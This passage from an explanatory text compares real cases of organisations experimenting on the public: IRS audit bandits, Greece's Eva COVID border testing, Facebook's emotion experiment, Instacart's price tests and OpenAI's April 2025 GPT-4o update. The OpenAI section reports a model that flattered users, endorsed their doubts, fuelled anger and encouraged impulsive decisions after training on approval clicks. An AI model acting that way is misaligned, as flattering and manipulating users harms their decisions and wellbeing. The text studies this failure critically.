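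The simulation suggests that better targeting would spare honest taxpayers from audits, since 38% of the targeted audits found under $200, compared with 53% of random ones. But the IRS doesn't choose all its audits at random now, so the real improvement would be smaller than the table implies.

The UCB method also shows how exploration can burden one group for little benefit. It audited more people with high incomes than the greedy method did, but didn't find more tax. Predictions for those people had larger errors, and UCB gives priority to people whose predictions are more uncertain. Some of that uncertainty may come from real differences between wealthy taxpayers that no number of audits would remove. In 2022, Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was using results from this and related research to improve its selection methods, but this doesn't mean that the IRS had deployed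 the bandit.

### Coronavirus tests at the Greek border

Greece used a bandit algorithm called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. The country had reopened to tourists that summer and could test only a fraction of the people arriving. The project began after Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek professor of data science in California, emailed the prime minister to offer help, according to MIT LIDS.

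*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva worked. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' ages and sexes. Eva sorted travellers into types and estimated each type's infection rate from about two weeks of recent tests. It then gave each type a score that combined the estimated rate with its uncertainty, much as UCB does. Eva allocated many tests to types with high estimated rates, and also to some types with moderate rates whose estimates were very uncertain.

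The uncertainty was large because only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected. Even if the rate in some region were 1%, five times the average, tests of 50 people from there would find no infections about 60% of the time. Infection rates could also rise within days. A greedy system would soon have had no recent results from types it rated as safe, and could have missed an outbreak among them. Since laboratories took up to two days, Eva also allowed for tests already under way, so that it didn't keep sending tests to the same type before the first results came back.

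In August and September, about 42,000 households a day submitted forms, and Greece tested about one in six of those that arrived, or roughly 7,000 households a day. Their members had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours until the results came, and nearly all of them were healthy. A traveller chosen for exploration could therefore lose up to two days of a holiday. The main alternative, requiring everyone from a country to bring a negative test, was also a burden. Travel from a country fell by about 39% when Greece imposed this requirement.

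The government was open about using Eva. At a press conference in July 2020, an official called it an asset for reopening the country, according to WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022). But travellers could not learn from that announcement whether Eva had picked them because people like them were often infected or because it had little data on them. Officials did get this explanation. Bastani and colleagues chose a score without random draws partly so that ministers could see why Eva was testing groups that did not look especially risky.

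At the height of the season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found. In October, when fewer travellers arrived and a larger share of them were tested, the ratio fell to 1.36. In the main season, Eva also found 25% to 45% more of these travellers than rules based on a country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have found. Those published figures were nearly useless for predicting infection among travellers. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same main results for the version published in *Nature*.

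These figures compare the whole system with random testing or published statistics. They don't show how much exploration contributed, because Bastani and colleagues did not compare Eva with a greedy system that used the same forms and test results. Eva's designers also calculated the comparison with random testing themselves, by reweighting Eva's results according to each kind of traveller's chance of being tested. A *Nature* editorial, excerpted in The Living Library's *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021), accepted the results but listed independent checks of accuracy among the challenges such systems raise.

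The editorial also raised concerns about privacy and about how governments could get consent to use such data. Eva's designers had met with lawyers and epidemiologists beforehand and left out facts that might have improved its predictions, such as travellers' occupations. Eva received pseudonymised results in batches instead of live results with names. It ended up defining types of traveller by country and region alone, although Greece also collected travellers' ages and sexes.

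Greece stopped using Eva once tests were plentiful and vaccines were available. By then there was little need to explore, because a country that can test everyone has no reason to choose which groups to test.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

Facebook shows its users only some of their friends' posts and regularly tests the algorithm that selects them. For one week in January 2012, it varied how many emotional posts 689,003 people saw. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

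Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Each time users opened their feeds, Facebook left out some of the positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. The chance that it would leave out such a post ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user's account number. Each group had its own control group, for whom Facebook left out a similar share of posts regardless of content. Two control groups were necessary because 47% of posts contained positive words and only 22% contained negative ones. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

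The researchers then counted words in the users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Participants who posted wrote nearly 200 words on average that week, so the largest of these effects is about one fewer positive word for every five people. People also wrote roughly 3% less when Facebook left out positive posts.

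Kramer and his co-authors argued that effects this small still matter on such a large network, where they would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But that total is little help in judging whether any one user was harmed. The paper reports averages, so a serious effect on a few users who were already depressed might not show up. Word counts are also only an indirect measure of how people feel.

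Facebook didn't tell the users about the experiment, but the paper stated that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. A Forbes headline collected in The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014) reported that Facebook added "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project, since Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

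The paper caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that one of the researchers received hundreds of emails from worried members of the public. The backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook.

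Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published a statement of concern the following month. Verma wrote that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper, but that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook apologised for how it had handled the study, and in October 2014 it changed its procedures. Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) quotes the company's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, as saying that it should have considered ways to do the research without an experiment. Studies of particular groups or of "deeply personal" matters would now get an enhanced review, with help from a panel of employees from different departments. EPIC (2014), a privacy group that had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, thought the new guidelines were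 an improvement but still had doubts about advertising companies testing people. By 2016, everyone who did research at the company had to attend training on the review process, according to Facebook (2016).

The drawback of Schroepfer's suggestion is that, without an experiment, Facebook would have had to compare people whose friends happened to be cheerful with people whose friends were not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. The reforms also dealt with research on sensitive subjects, while most tests of a feed algorithm concern routine matters, such as how many people click.

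### Instacart's price tests

Instacart lets people order groceries from local shops through an app. In 2022, it bought Eversight, a company whose software tests prices on shoppers. Outside researchers documented the price tests in September 2025 by having volunteers put the same groceries in their Instacart carts, from the same shop and at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), written with Consumer Reports, describes five of these comparisons at supermarkets in four cities. In all, 437 people took part, and the analysis covers the 193 whose screenshots were complete and correct.

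About three in four items had more than one price. The gap between the lowest and the highest averaged 13% and reached 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

In Instacart's price test, shoppers fell into groups, and some groups saw higher prices for most products. In Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of shoppers got the lowest total. The burden of the test therefore fell on particular people, at least for that day's shopping. If Instacart had drawn a separate price for every item, high and low prices would mostly have cancelled out over a basket of about twenty items.

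Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends. The calculation compares a household that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. Instacart said the figure was wrong, partly because it extrapolates from short tests to a whole year. If the company kept drawing new groups at random, a household's high and low prices would tend to even out, but shoppers could not check how often it drew new groups.

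Instacart said these were ordinary A/B tests that involved only ten retailers and used no personal data. It said it assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and shop, and temporarily showed some of them slightly higher prices than before and others slightly lower ones. The volunteers' prices fit that account, since age, race, sex, income and past use of Instacart did not explain them. This evidence is fairly weak, because there were only about 40 usable submissions per shop and the volunteers were not representative of shoppers.

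Eversight told retailers on its web page that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and described the price changes as negligible. Shoppers could not blame Target for the price tests, because Target had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart copied Target's public prices and was testing how much to add for its own costs.

Retailers learned from the tests how strongly customers react to the price of each product. Instacart said this helps shops decide where to cut prices for everyone. It also advertised that the software could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3% and its extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. A jobseeker who tries a doubtful programme at least helps later jobseekers, but a shopper who pays $4.79 for eggs without complaint may help the shop charge later shoppers more.

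The study appeared on 9 December 2025. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that Instacart ended all tests of item prices on 22 December. The company said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". People who order the same item from the same shop at the same time now see the same price. Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches. They and food brands can also still test discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, so two customers may still pay different amounts.

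### Do pricing laws cover random tests?

Most of the American laws and bills that people cited against Instacart would not have stopped the kind of tests the company describes, because they concern prices based on personal data. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires companies to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A price that depends only on a random draw doesn't fit that description. The law is aimed mainly at companies that study customers to learn what they will pay, though a lawyer might argue that random tests also use personal data, because an app needs a shopper's account or device to keep her in the same price group.

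The federal bills have the same limit. The Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, introduced in July 2025, would ban automated systems from setting individual prices based on personal data or behaviour. Senator Ruben Gallego announced the One Fair Price Act, which also deals with personal data, on the day the Instacart study appeared. In the states, a Colorado bill failed after businesses objected. Lawmakers narrowed a California bill to grocers that use personal information to raise prices, and its sponsor then postponed it until 2026.

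General consumer law is broader, because the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices whatever data a company uses. It might apply to another pattern that Groundwork Collaborative found. All the volunteers at one Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and up to $5.59 for others. FTC guidance treats a discount from a fictitious original price as deceptive. A truthful but random price would be harder to prove deceptive, so a regulator would probably have to argue that it is unfair.

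In December 2025, the FTC sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information, about its pricing (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That month, Instacart also agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle a separate case about delivery fees and subscriptions. On 8 January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its pricing and of its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. She complained that customers could reach the page with the company's disclosures only through fine print. In February, Gardner and Gedye (2026) presented the investigation, in *Same Cart Different Price*, to a working group on consumer protection at the United Nations' trade and development body.

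Senator Chuck Schumer's request addressed random tests more directly. According to Quartz, he urged the FTC to seek clearer on-screen warnings when a company places shoppers in a price test. Such a rule would apply whether or not the company used personal data. It would also change the test's results, because some shoppers would see the warning and look for a lower price elsewhere.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

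AI companies also try out new models on some of their users before releasing them to everyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

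Before the release, OpenAI had run automated evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and then given it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The company looked at how often these users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they preferred and how much they used ChatGPT. The results were good. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model because the users in the test had liked it.

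The A/B test showed which model people liked, as designed. But people often like a model that agrees with them, so a high rating can be a sign of sycophancy. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the update, which the company thinks weakened the training signal that had held sycophancy in check. Because the A/B test relied on similar clicks, it was ill-suited to catching the problem.

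In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The job-search experiment in Jordan also used a poor measure of success, though that one hid a benefit rather than a harm. At OpenAI, a bandit that learned from thumbs-up clicks would have made matters worse by moving more and more users to the sycophantic model.

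Most of the people affected were not in the test, which included only a small number of users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company released the update to them because it had misread the test results. A longer test that also measured whether people made worse decisions might have burdened a few thousand users and spared the rest.

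OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to explain such changes, including known limitations, and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and that in some cases it would add an early trial for users who opt in. Those users would know they were testing a model, but they may not resemble people who ask ChatGPT for advice late at night.

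### Comparing the cases

| Case | What varied | Who bore it | What they were told | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax audits | Who got a detailed audit | About 15,000 taxpayers a year | That the choice was random | The IRS cancelled the 1995 round but continues the newer programme |
| Greek border | Who had to take a test and isolate | About 7,000 households a day at the peak | That a system existed | Greece no longer needed it |
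| Facebook | How many emotional posts people saw | 689,003 users | Nothing beyond a general data policy | After one week, as planned; the outcry came two years later |
| Instacart | Grocery prices | An unknown number of shoppers | Nothing at the time | The company stopped after public criticism |
| OpenAI | Which version of a model people used | A small test group, then all users of the model | No announcement | The company withdrew the update within days |

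The strength of the public reaction did not follow the size of the measured burden. Facebook's experiment changed about one word for every five people and caused an international scandal. Research audits take far more of an honest taxpayer's time, and Greece kept thousands of healthy tourists indoors, but both met less protest. The IRS and Greece were more open than Facebook and Instacart, but they also had legal authority and a public purpose, and Greece was acting in an emergency, so these cases don't show that openness is enough to make people accept exploration. Opposition helped to end the 1995 round of audits even though it was not secret.

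In most of these cases, the organisation measured only part of what mattered. OpenAI measured approval but did not detect sycophancy. Instacart's tests could show how many people would buy eggs at $4.79, but not how they would feel about Instacart after learning that others had paid $3.99. Even a detailed audit fails to detect some hidden income, especially among the wealthy.

The company cases became public because Facebook's researchers published a paper, volunteers compared their Instacart carts, and OpenAI released its faulty model to everyone. Customer tests that nobody outside the company notices never enter the record. The known cases are mostly those that caused trouble or that somebody was proud of, which is another instance of selective labels. So we also can't use them to estimate how often companies explore on the public or how often it does harm.
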